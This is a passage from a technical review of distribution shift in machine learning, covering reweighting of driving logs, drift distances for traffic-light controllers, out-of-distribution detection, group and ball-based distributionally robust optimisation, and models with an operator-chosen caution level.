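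Each flagged region then gets a weight equal to its share of the second period divided by its share of the first, capped at a fixed maximum. Everything else keeps a weight of 1. Lu and colleagues used these weights to estimate the share of segments in a later period in which DiDi's own discomfort score exceeded a threshold. They kept the software version fixed so that they could fairly compare the estimate with the true figure. Estimates from the reweighted first period had relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50% for two later periods.

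They repeated the test with all kinds of driving, using about 90,000 segments a day. Without weights, the first day's figure was 4.21% too low for the second day and 6.49% too low for the third. With weights, the errors fell to 0.63% and 0.97%. But only about 1.1% of segments were uncomfortable, or roughly 1,000 a day, and two counts of that size can easily differ by 4% or 5% by chance. The errors that reweighting removed are hardly larger than that, so the close agreement may be partly due to chance, and results from many more days would show whether it is.

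The road tests also had only one baseline, which was to apply no correction. The researchers ran three older two-sample tests, but only on synthetic data, where all three detected the same shifts as the new test. The new test's practical advantage is that it scores every segment, which helps to locate the change. However, the regions it flags depend on how much each segment is compressed. With 10 numbers per segment instead of 64, the method flagged almost entirely different regions, although the corrected figure was about as accurate. With 128 numbers, it flagged none. The corrected figure therefore seems more trustworthy than the list of flagged regions.

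Lu and colleagues did not report a correction between two software versions, the comparison developers want. That correction would be harder because the 64 numbers also describe how the test car moved. If a new version brakes earlier, its segments look different even in identical traffic. The test could then report the improvement as a change in traffic, and reweighting could remove part of the improvement. One remedy would be to compress only what other road users did before the car responded. A company with enough cars could also drive both versions on the same streets in the same weeks, and would then need little correction.

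### Large weights and missing scenes

Suppose a vehicle drives the wrong way in 10 of the 1,000 segments in the first month's logs, and in 20% of the segments in the second month's. Each of the 10 has a weight of 0.20/0.01 = 20, and the other 990 have weights of about 0.81. If one more of the 10 included hard braking, the estimated share of segments with hard braking would rise by 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points without weights.

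A standard summary of this problem is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each segment. Here it is about 215, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 215 unweighted segments. In the cut-in example, where the largest weight is 2, 1,000 segments are still worth 800.

Lam, Li and Prusty (2019), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, note that the noise from reweighting is worst when the two distributions are far apart and the weights are poorly estimated. In an example in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017), the variance of the weights increases exponentially as the first data set covers a narrower range. Small effective samples are common when each input consists of many numbers, and *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) recommends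 selecting the relevant numbers before reweighting.

Lu and colleagues compress the segments and cap the weights, both of which reduce the noise. Capping leaves some bias because scenes that have become much more common count for too little. They prove that, even with ideal weights, reweighting a large sample is worthwhile only if the squared bias it removes exceeds the variance it adds. The added variance shrinks as the logs grow, but the bias of the uncorrected figure does not, so a small test fleet may do better with the uncorrected figure.

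If the first month has no flooded roads, p(x) is zero for them, q(x)/p(x) is undefined, and there are no results to reweight. Analysts leave such cases out. Lu and colleagues exclude neighbourhoods that come almost entirely from one period. Chen and colleagues exclude cells without data on human traffic, which held about 0.01% of Waymo's miles, too few for the omission to matter. For a move to a new city, the excluded share could be large, and a corrected figure means little unless its publisher states that share.

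### Simpler distances, tried on traffic lights

Developers could also measure with a single number how far conditions have moved from the training data, and stop trusting the model when that number gets too large. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, tested this on a traffic-light controller that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is normally the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Their simpler formula for traffic compares the share of vehicles making each of eight movements through the junction, such as a left turn from the north, and takes the largest difference.

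They trained the controller on one morning hour at a junction in Orem, Utah, and simulated three other hours of the same day:

| Hour | Distance from training hour | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training) | 0 | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 635 s |

By this measure, the two afternoon hours are almost equally far from the training hour, but travel took twice as long in the second. The measure uses only shares of traffic, so it ignores the total number of vehicles. If every direction had twice the training hour's traffic, the distance would still be zero.

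Tonguz and Taschin then varied distance and traffic volume separately. On average, travel time rose by 42% for each 0.02 increase in distance and by 76% for each additional 500 vehicles per hour. They suggest that a transport department could withdraw a controller when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. This rule is risky because, in their own data, travel time had already tripled between 9 and 10 am, when the distance was only 0.032.

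*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) uses another distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to study MetaLight, a controller designed to adapt to new traffic from a small amount of data. In synthetic traffic, MetaLight's travel times were 4% to 22% longer than those of a controller trained for that traffic, and the worst result came where the shares had shifted strongly. A controller with no adaptation was up to 66% slower, in a scenario with 30% more traffic overall, a change this distance also doesn't measure. MetaLight adapts in about two minutes, while training a new controller takes two hours, so a city might accept moderately longer travel times.

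### Detecting unfamiliar scenes on the road

Two-sample tests and distance measures compare whole sets of data, usually after the drive. Out-of-distribution detection checks each input during the drive and flags any that are too unlike the training data for the model's output to be reliable. The car can then slow down, stop or request human help.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model from separate ones that wrap around it. A built-in detector may flag an image if the model gives no label a high probability. A separate one may measure how far the new input is from the training data. The built-in kind needs less computing, but its quality depends on the model it is supposed to check.

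Unfamiliar inputs can come from inside or outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which a car's developers intend it to drive. Hodge and colleagues use road signs as an example. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered, and a detector that measures only distance from that data would not flag the sign.

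False alarms are a problem here, as they were in the hospital. Suppose one scene in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those scenes and 5% of the rest. Fewer than one in fifty of its alarms would be correct.

A fleet needs both a run-time detector and a two-sample test because each can miss changes that the other would catch. If cut-ins rise from 20% to 40% of driving, a two-sample test would find the change easily, but a run-time detector can miss it because each cut-in is no more unusual than before. A single flooded road hardly affects a comparison of two months of driving, but a good detector would flag it as soon as a car encountered it.

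Neither reweighting nor run-time detection helps with concept shift. If a city bans right turns on red from the first of June, the two-sample test finds no difference between May and June, every weight is 1, and the run-time detector flags nothing. Taschin and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which the same queue at a traffic light develops differently over the next few minutes than it did in training. For example, cars may keep arriving because a concert has just ended nearby, which changes the best signal for that queue.

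Detecting a concept shift requires comparing the model's outputs with what is now correct, or tracking outcomes. Even a change in outcomes can have more than one explanation. If a new software version still does worse after reweighting, the software may be at fault, or the correct behaviour in the same scenes may have changed.

### What a performance figure covers

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conditions of a test are part of any claim based on it. Companies testing in California have had to report how often their cars' automated driving disengaged. Each company chooses where and in what weather it tests, so a low rate may reflect good software or easy conditions. Federal crash reports don't include the distance driven, and Jang (2026) points out in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that only a few operators publish their mileage.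 Jang instead compared the types of crash that automated and human-driven vehicles have. This comparison covers every operator but can't show which kind of vehicle crashes more often.

The time of day alone can change a result. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that people crash 2 to 6 times as often between midnight and 4 am as on average, and that the company's fleet does about four times as much of its driving overnight as human drivers do. Over 127 million miles, the fleet had 359 fewer injury crashes than Waymo would expect from human drivers at the same places and times. More than half of that difference, 189 crashes, came between 8 pm and 4 am. The same software would probably prevent fewer crashes per mile if the fleet carried only daytime commuters. These are Waymo's own figures, and Lin and colleagues note that the operator often has both the best data for such a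 comparison and an interest in its outcome.

Separate figures for different conditions are more useful than one average. An average of 1.8 hard-braking events per 100 km applies only where 20% of driving involves cut-ins. If the developer publishes the underlying rates, 1 without cut-ins and 5 with them, an operator whose routes involve cut-ins 60% of the time can calculate that the same car will brake hard about 3.4 times per 100 km.

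## Training for the worst-off group in image and text classifiers

The developer of an image classifier often can't know what mix of images its users will have. One response is to train for the mix on which the classifier does worst. Training for the worst case over a set of distributions is usually called distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO. In group DRO, the developer divides the training data into groups, and the set contains every possible mix of those groups.

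### The Waterbirds experiment

The standard test of group DRO is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Bird type and background together define four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

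A classifier that used only the background would classify 95% of such images correctly but get every waterbird on land wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to minimize average loss. Its accuracy was 97.3% on new images with the same group proportions, but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average barely reflects such failures, because getting every waterbird on land wrong would lower it by only 1.2 percentage points.

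Group DRO replaces the average with

min over f of max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the risk of model f in group g. This covers every mix of the groups, since a weighted average of the group risks can't exceed the highest of them. The developer has to know which group each training image belongs to. The model doesn't receive the group in use, and couldn't, because the group includes the answer.

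### Updating the group weights

The training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, and the weights add up to 1. At each step it measures the losses, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the weighted loss:

q_g ← q_g exp(η ℓ_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(η ℓ_h)

θ ← θ − α Σ_g q_g ∇ℓ_g(θ)

Here ℓ_g is the current loss in group g, η sets how fast the weights change, and α sets the step size for the parameters.

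Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.1 and 0.9, and η = 1. The first weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and the second 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.230. Dividing both by their sum, 1.782, gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed at 0.1 and 0.9 for the next step, the weights would move to 0.17 and 0.83. The weights stop changing when the two groups have equal losses.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained on whichever group was currently worst, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual update adds less than 5% to the training time. They prove that this update approaches the best solution when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped in the parameters), but the loss of a neural network is not convex.

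### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues also used two larger data sets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words like "never", so a model can wrongly label a pair of sentences a contradiction because it contains such a word.

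The table gives percent accuracy on new examples. "Strong penalty" means penalizing large parameters 1,000 to 10,000 times more heavily than usual, and "early stopping" means stopping after one to three passes through the training data.

| | Average-case training: average | Average-case training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
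| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard settings | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

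With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. It helped on Waterbirds, but the worst group still lagged by 20 points. Its effect was limited because these networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example. The loss in each group is then close to zero, so a model that minimises the average loss also minimises the maximum, and the update rule multiplies every group's weight by roughly e^0 = 1. The errors appear only on new images, because a network can memorise 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

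Both the strong penalty and early stopping are forms of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. A regularised network has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. Under the strong penalty, average-case training sacrificed accuracy on the rare birds, with only 35.7% accuracy in the worst group even on the training images. Group DRO achieved 97.5% on the same measure, and most of the gain carried over to new images.

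Small groups still lose more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. Under the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

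Tuning was easier than usual because the validation set was built to include many images from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. A random sample of 1,200 images in the training proportions would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, so a single error would change the measured accuracy for that group by about 7 percentage points.

After a wider search for good settings, average-case training reached 97.0% accuracy on average and 63.7% in the worst group, while group DRO reached 93.5% and 91.4%. An operator whose images have the same mix as the training set loses 3.5 percentage points of average accuracy by using the group DRO network. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both networks, and their share grows while the other groups keep their relative proportions, the group DRO network becomes more accurate overall when that share passes about 12%, ten times the share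 in training.

### Balls of distributions around the data

Group DRO requires the developer to guess in advance which groups a model might fail on. Ball-based DRO doesn't. It considers every distribution Q within a distance ε of the training distribution P:

min over f of max over Q with d(Q, P) ≤ ε of R_Q(f).

A radius ε of zero gives the average-case objective, and a larger radius gives more caution. Take the earlier models A and B, with risks of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 for A and 0.20, 0.20 and 0.25 for B at the three sites. If d is the total variation distance, the worst distribution in the ball moves a probability of ε from the best sites to the worst one. The worst-case risks are then

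A: 0.167 + 0.35ε

B: 0.217 + 0.05ε

up to ε = 2/3, where the third site has all the probability. Model A is better for a radius below 1/6 and model B for one above it.

A third model, C, has a risk of 0.24 at every site. When the radius exceeds about 0.47, C has the lowest worst-case risk of the three models. But B has a lower risk than C at two of the three sites, and A's risk at those two sites is about a fifth of C's. An operator would regret choosing C almost anywhere except the third site, where its risk is 0.01 lower than B's.

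A still larger set can make the solution useless. Suppose a classifier gives a probability for "waterbird", and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the set allows any image to have either label, the classifier minimizes its worst-case loss by answering 50% for every image. Its loss is then 0.69 on each image, whereas any more confident answer would have a higher loss if the label were the opposite.

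Even moderate sets can contain implausible distributions. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024) reports that the worst distribution in many popular sets puts all its probability on a few outcomes, even if real outcomes vary continuously. In one classic problem, where a newspaper seller decides how many copies to stock, the worst-case demand takes only two values, so the seller plans for demand that is unlikely to occur.

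Critics of DRO call this conservatism, and researchers have responded in several ways. Tsang and Shehadeh minimise a mixture, (1 − θ) times the average loss plus θ times the worst-case loss. With the third site as the worst case, model A beats model B whenever θ is below 0.25. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) instead restricts the kind of change, and shows that assuming covariate shift or label shift avoids the extreme caution that comes from allowing Q to differ from P in any way. Group DRO also restricts the kind of change, since it allows the proportions of the groups to change by any amount but not the distribution of images within each group.

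### Expected cost and sensitivity

In the formulas for A and B, the first number is the expected risk and the second is how fast the worst-case risk grows with the radius. Model A has the lower expected risk, and model B is less sensitive to errors in the assumed distribution. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, show that this holds generally for small balls:

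worst-case cost ≈ expected cost + g(ε) × sensitivity,

where g(ε) grows with the radius. Solving the DRO problem is thus almost the same as minimising a weighted sum of two separate goals. As the radius increases, the solutions trace a nearly optimal frontier, along which sensitivity can hardly fall unless expected cost rises.

The measure of sensitivity depends on the distance. For total variation, it is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest costs, and for a large family of smoother distances, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the costs. For a set that mixes the average with conditional value-at-risk, it is the difference between the two.

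Gotoh and colleagues illustrate this with a shop that orders stock for uncertain demand, which is usually low but occasionally very high. Ordering 24 units gives the lowest expected cost. One robust solution, which reduces the standard deviation of the cost, is to order 44. Another is to order 18. Its set guards against errors in the probabilities of low costs, so the shop is more exposed to high demand than if it had ignored robustness. The shape of the set therefore matters as well as its size.

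With a small ball of the first kind, sensitivity fell from 211 to 190 while expected profit fell from 13.2 to 10.3. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the shop's finances, and Gotoh and colleagues say that there is no correct radius. They also criticise two common ways of choosing one. Some analysts make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with 95% confidence, but that confidence level has no particular connection to how well the decision performs. Others choose the radius with the lowest average cost on held-out data, which ignores sensitivity.

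This answers much of the conservatism objection, since a developer can choose a smaller radius if a solution is too cautious. But it also means that a robust model isn't simply a better model, because how cautious to be is a matter of preference, and the developer who picks the radius decides it for the operator. The result is an approximation for small radii, and it assumes that training finds the best solution, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

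### Tests on new hospitals, cameras and image styles

All four Waterbirds groups occur in the training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested group DRO on ten data sets with shifts that arise in real use. Group DRO beat average-case training on one and scored lower on the other nine. The table shows five of the ten, and higher scores are better.

| Task and measure | Average-case training | Group DRO |
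|---|---|---|
| Toxic online comments, accuracy in the worst demographic group | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animal species from new wildlife cameras, F1 score | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Land use in later satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Product reviews by new users, accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 |

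Some of the losses are small, and the one for tumours is well within the variation between training runs, but the pattern makes sense. The comments data set, CivilComments, is the only one of the ten where the shift changes only the proportions of groups the model has already seen. For tumours, group DRO prepares the model for the hardest of the training hospitals, but the new hospital may be difficult for another reason.

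Koh and colleagues picked ten data sets whose shifts caused large losses of accuracy, so the collection isn't a random sample of deployments. They left out data sets whose shifts didn't cause large losses, including one that tested object recognition for driving in different places.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), using DomainBed, a standard set of tests on seven image data sets. Each test holds back one domain, such as sketches, and trains on the others, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained 45,900 networks, giving nine methods the same architecture and tuning effort. Average-case training scored 67.0% on the unseen domains, and group DRO scored 65.5%. None of the eight alternatives beat average-case training by more than one point. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, partly because they compared their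 methods with weaker versions of average-case training.

However, DomainBed measures average accuracy, while group DRO aims to improve accuracy on the worst-off group. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) also found group DRO behind across five of these data sets, with an accuracy of 60.9% against 63.3%. But it points out that each data set has only four or six domains, too few for a meaningful comparison of performance in the worst domains.

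In *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider the DomainBed result too pessimistic. Their method selects the training images with the highest losses, then hides the features the network relies on most so that it has to learn others. Of the methods they compared, only theirs consistently beat average-case training, both when the style of the images changed and when a misleading correlation changed. For two of their seven data sets, they chose the settings using data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept this as a valid benchmark, because a developer wouldn't have that data.

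### Group balancing and last-layer retraining

If the groups are known, a developer can also sample training examples equally from each group, which is simpler than updating group weights. Sagawa and colleagues found that this achieved most of group DRO's gain on images. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On the text dataset MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with average-case training and 77.7% with group DRO. Equal sampling does not adjust for how hard each group is, and it apparently led the network to fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

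In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason for balancing. They prove that the best training distribution for minimizing worst-case risk over all sufficiently varied distributions is the uniform one, which covers all parts of the input domain equally. The proof does not account for differences between learning methods or the noise in small samples. Giving rare examples very large weights can also reduce accuracy on familiar data, so they suggest capping the weights.

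*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) studies last-layer retraining, which changes even less. The developer first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then refits only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into an answer. In one common version, the data for refitting contain equal numbers of examples from each group. This can work if the network already represents the bird well enough but gives the background too much weight.

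*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports higher worst-group accuracy for last-layer retraining than for group DRO on all three benchmarks. The gap was small on Waterbirds (92.3% vs. 91.6%) but larger on another benchmark (87.3% vs. 76.1%). Last-layer retraining needed group labels only for the validation data, while group DRO also needed them for the training data.

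Recent work has otherwise reproduced the early results for group DRO. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, all close to the figures from 2019 and 2020. Regularisation is still important. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes group DRO with early stopping as the most competitive version.

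Group DRO can lose much of its advantage when a developer applies it only to the last layer. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) did this and reached 65.4% in the worst group on Waterbirds and 75.7% on CelebA, compared with the published 91.4% and 88.9% for whole networks. The comparison is loose because the features came from a deliberately simple training run and the evaluation data were different. Still, the results suggest that the published gains may not carry over to versions of the method that take less compute.

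### When the worst-off group should decide

The case for worst-group training is strongest when the developer knows the groups and serious harm to any of them is unacceptable. CivilComments comes close. Average-case training classifies 92.2% of comments correctly overall but gets 44% wrong in the worst demographic group. If a forum used this model to remove toxic comments, the people affected by those errors would gain nothing from its accuracy on other groups. An average lets high accuracy on a large group make up for low accuracy on a small one. If the operator finds that tradeoff unacceptable, the average is the wrong objective, however closely the forum's comments resemble the training data.

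A classifier has to label each comment or bird photo before anyone knows which group it belongs to, so the operator can't choose a model for each group the way a hospital can choose one for its site. One model has to serve every group, and the developer has to decide how to balance them.

Training for the worst-off group often lowers average accuracy only modestly. In the tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 88.9% and lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9%. On MultiNLI, it raised worst-group accuracy by 11.3 points and lowered the average by 1.4. But the objective doesn't guarantee acceptable worst-group accuracy. On CivilComments, group DRO still misclassified 30% of the worst group, and an operator who finds that intolerable needs better data or human reviewers.

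The groups used in training don't have to be exact for the method to help. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA test after replacing the gender label with one for lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with average-case training.

Leaving out a group altogether does far more damage. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removed all waterbirds on land and landbirds on water from the training set, and group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. Background always matched bird type in the two remaining groups, so relying on the background no longer raised the highest group loss.

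The mix of examples within a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within a rare Waterbirds group, and most methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, which trains against a ball of distributions around each group, kept its accuracy high. This method combines the developer's knowledge of the groups with some protection against changes inside them, but the developer again has to choose a radius.

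## Models that let the operator choose the level of caution

Group DRO and ball-based DRO both fix the level of caution during training. Singh and colleagues propose letting the operator choose it at deployment. Besides the usual input x, their model takes a number λ between 0 and 1 that sets the level of caution. The model is meant to minimize the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at that λ, which ranges from the average at λ = 0 to the worst case as λ approaches 1.

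### The argument for leaving λ open

The argument runs as follows:

1. The developer has data from several environments but doesn't know where operators will use the model. More data from the same environments can't settle this.
2. Without that knowledge, the data often can't rank two models. One is clearly better only if it does at least as well under every distribution the developer considers possible.
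3. Choosing between the remaining models means deciding how much the bad environments should count. This is partly a value judgement, and it belongs to the operator, who knows the setting and answers for the errors.
4. The developer often can't find out the operator's judgement before training. The two may work for different organisations, and one model may serve many operators who disagree or later change their minds.
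5. Training should therefore not fix the choice.

In the three-site example, neither model A nor model B is better everywhere, and no further data from those sites would change that.

The easiest claim to dispute is that the operator should choose the level of caution. A hospital's errors also harm its patients, and a regulator may not want each hospital to set its own level. Even if the whole argument is accepted, it is simpler to train a handful of ordinary models at different values of λ and ship them all. An adjustable model is worth having only if it is better or cheaper than that set.

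### Training one model for every λ

In *You Only Train Once*, Dosovitskiy and Djolonga introduced the idea of giving a network its own objective as an input. Dosovitskiy (2020) explains in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training* that an image compressor has to balance picture quality against file size, and that developers used to train a separate network for each balance. In loss-conditional training, the developer draws a random balance for each training example, feeds it to the network and uses the same balance to compute the loss. The user can then vary the balance with a single network.

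*Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) uses this method to cover a range of trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms, which the transplant and orthopaedic wards weighed differently. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies it to other loss functions designed for rare classes.

Singh and colleagues replace the balance with λ, the level of caution. A small part of their network turns λ into adjustments to the main part, so the same image can produce a different answer at a different λ. They object to drawing λ during training from a distribution that the developer fixes in advance. Drawing every value equally often treats all levels of caution as equally important, though no operator has said they are. The choice of distribution can matter because a real network may have to get worse at one λ to improve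 at another. A perfectly flexible network would learn the best model at each λ from any distribution that covers them all.

They therefore look for a model that is Pareto optimal over λ, which means that no other model has a CVaR at least as low at every λ and lower at some λ. For each λ, let v_λ be the gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises CVaR at that λ fastest. At each training step, the algorithm looks for the distribution Q over λ whose average gradient is shortest,

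Q* = argmin over Q of ‖ E[v_λ] ‖, with λ drawn from Q,

and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction. If v is this shortest average, then v · v_λ ≥ ‖v‖² for every λ, so the step lowers CVaR at every level of caution.

For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are (4, 1) at λ = 0 and (−1, 1) near λ = 1. Equal weights give an average gradient of (1.5, 1). Its dot product is 7 with the first gradient and −0.5 with the second, so a small step in the opposite direction to this average helps the operator who wants good average performance but harms the cautious one. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the shortest weighted average, (0, 1). Its dot product with each gradient is 1, so both operators gain equally. When the shortest weighted average is zero, no small step can help every operator, and training stops.

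The published implementation only approximates this. The proof requires Q to range over all distributions, but the code searches only the two-parameter Beta family and estimates the gradients from a sample of λ values. Some steps may therefore harm some operators. Even the ideal algorithm can stop at many different Pareto-optimal models, depending on its starting point and the sizes of the gradients. If the network can't perform as well as possible at every λ, training still makes a compromise that no operator chose.

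### Regret on synthetic data and bike rentals

Singh and colleagues compare models by maximum regret, the largest regret over every λ that an operator might have. They measure regret at each λ against a model trained for exactly that λ.

The first data set is synthetic, and its output is the input times a slope, plus noise. The slope varies by environment and lies either between 1 and 1.1 or between −1.1 and −1. There are 250 training environments and 250 test environments. The second data set has 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, and the model predicts rentals from the weather. The four seasons of one year are the training environments, and those of the next year are the test environments.

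| Maximum regret | Synthetic data | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, average case | 6.177 | 4.81 |
| Fixed model, worst case | 2.010 | 0.66 |
| Adjustable model, λ drawn uniformly | 0.935 | 0.72 |
| Adjustable model, Pareto steps | 0.867 and 0.56 | 0.42 |

Singh and colleagues tested the Pareto version twice on synthetic data, once against the fixed models and once against other adjustable models. In the second experiment, it scored 0.56 and the version with uniform drawing scored 0.935. Much of the improvement over the fixed models therefore comes from making λ an input. The bike data support this less clearly, since the version with uniform drawing did no better than the fixed worst-case model.

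Maximum regret is also a worst-case measure, but over operators instead of environments. The average-case model scores badly because it performs poorly for the most cautious operators, though an operator who wants the best average performance has no reason to regret using it. If few operators are cautious, typical regret could be much smaller than the maximum in the table.

The synthetic figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the data. If half the slopes are near 1 and half near −1, the best slope under squared error is close to zero both on average and in the worst case, so the two fixed models should hardly differ. A regret of 6.177 looks more like what comes from fitting one group and ignoring the other, which would happen if one group were much larger.

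The adjustable model did have one advantage on the bike data. At high λ, it did better than fixed models trained for exactly that λ. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding data from easier environments when λ is high. Of the four seasons, a fixed worst-case model learns mainly from the hardest, while the adjustable model also learns from the others when it trains at lower λ.

### Coloured digits

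The third experiment uses handwritten digits labelled "low" (0 to 4) or "high" (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the relationship between colour and label depends on the environment. In seven of the ten training environments, at least 86% of red digits are labelled "low". In the other three, the shares are 42%, 30% and 1%.

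| Accuracy (%) | Red always means "low" | Colour means nothing | Red always means "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group DRO | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
| V-REx, which penalises unequal risks | 72.7 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Adjustable model | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The adjustable model does well in all three test environments, but Singh and colleagues set λ to 0 for the environment that resembles most of the training data and near 1 for the other two. To do the same, an operator would have to know which kind of environment to expect. An operator with that knowledge who had both the average-case model and the V-REx model could have switched between them and scored 96.1%, 69.5% and 68.5%, almost the same as the adjustable model. Most of the adjustable model's lead over any single fixed model therefore comes from the operator's knowledge of the environment.

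λ is also a poor way to express such knowledge. An operator who knows that red always means "high" in the new environment could reach 100% with a model trained there. No value of λ tells the adjustable model to reverse the meaning of red. Near λ = 1 it can only rely less on colour, which gives 70.3%.

Caution barely helped when the training data contained no environment of the unusual kind. Singh and colleagues trained on two environments in which red meant "low" 90% and 80% of the time, and tested on one in which it meant "low" 10% of the time. The adjustable model reached 28.4% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for average-case training. CVaR can only reweight the training environments, and relying on colour works in both of them. Adding λ times the variance of the risks to the objective raised accuracy to 71.4%, close to the 73.5% of a model trained on grey digits. However, λ then also controls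 how strongly training pushes the risks towards equality, so it can no longer be read simply as a share of environments.

### Quantiles as an alternative

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* scored 71.4% on the same test without an added penalty. Its objective is to find the model with the lowest limit t that its risk stays under in a share α of environments:

min over f and t of t, subject to Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ α,

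where R_e(f) is the risk of model f in environment e. The method smooths the training risks into a curve whose tail extends beyond the highest risk observed. As α approaches 1, the tail dominates, and the way to shorten it is to make the risks equal across environments. For the digits, that means ignoring colour.

An operator may find α easier to interpret than λ. At α = 0.9, there is a 90% chance that a new hospital's risk is no higher than t. This holds only if new hospitals come from the same pool as the training hospitals, and the estimate is precise only if there are many training hospitals. Singh and colleagues object that relying on such a pool brings back the assumption that deployment resembles training, now at the level of whole hospitals. The developer still chooses α before training.

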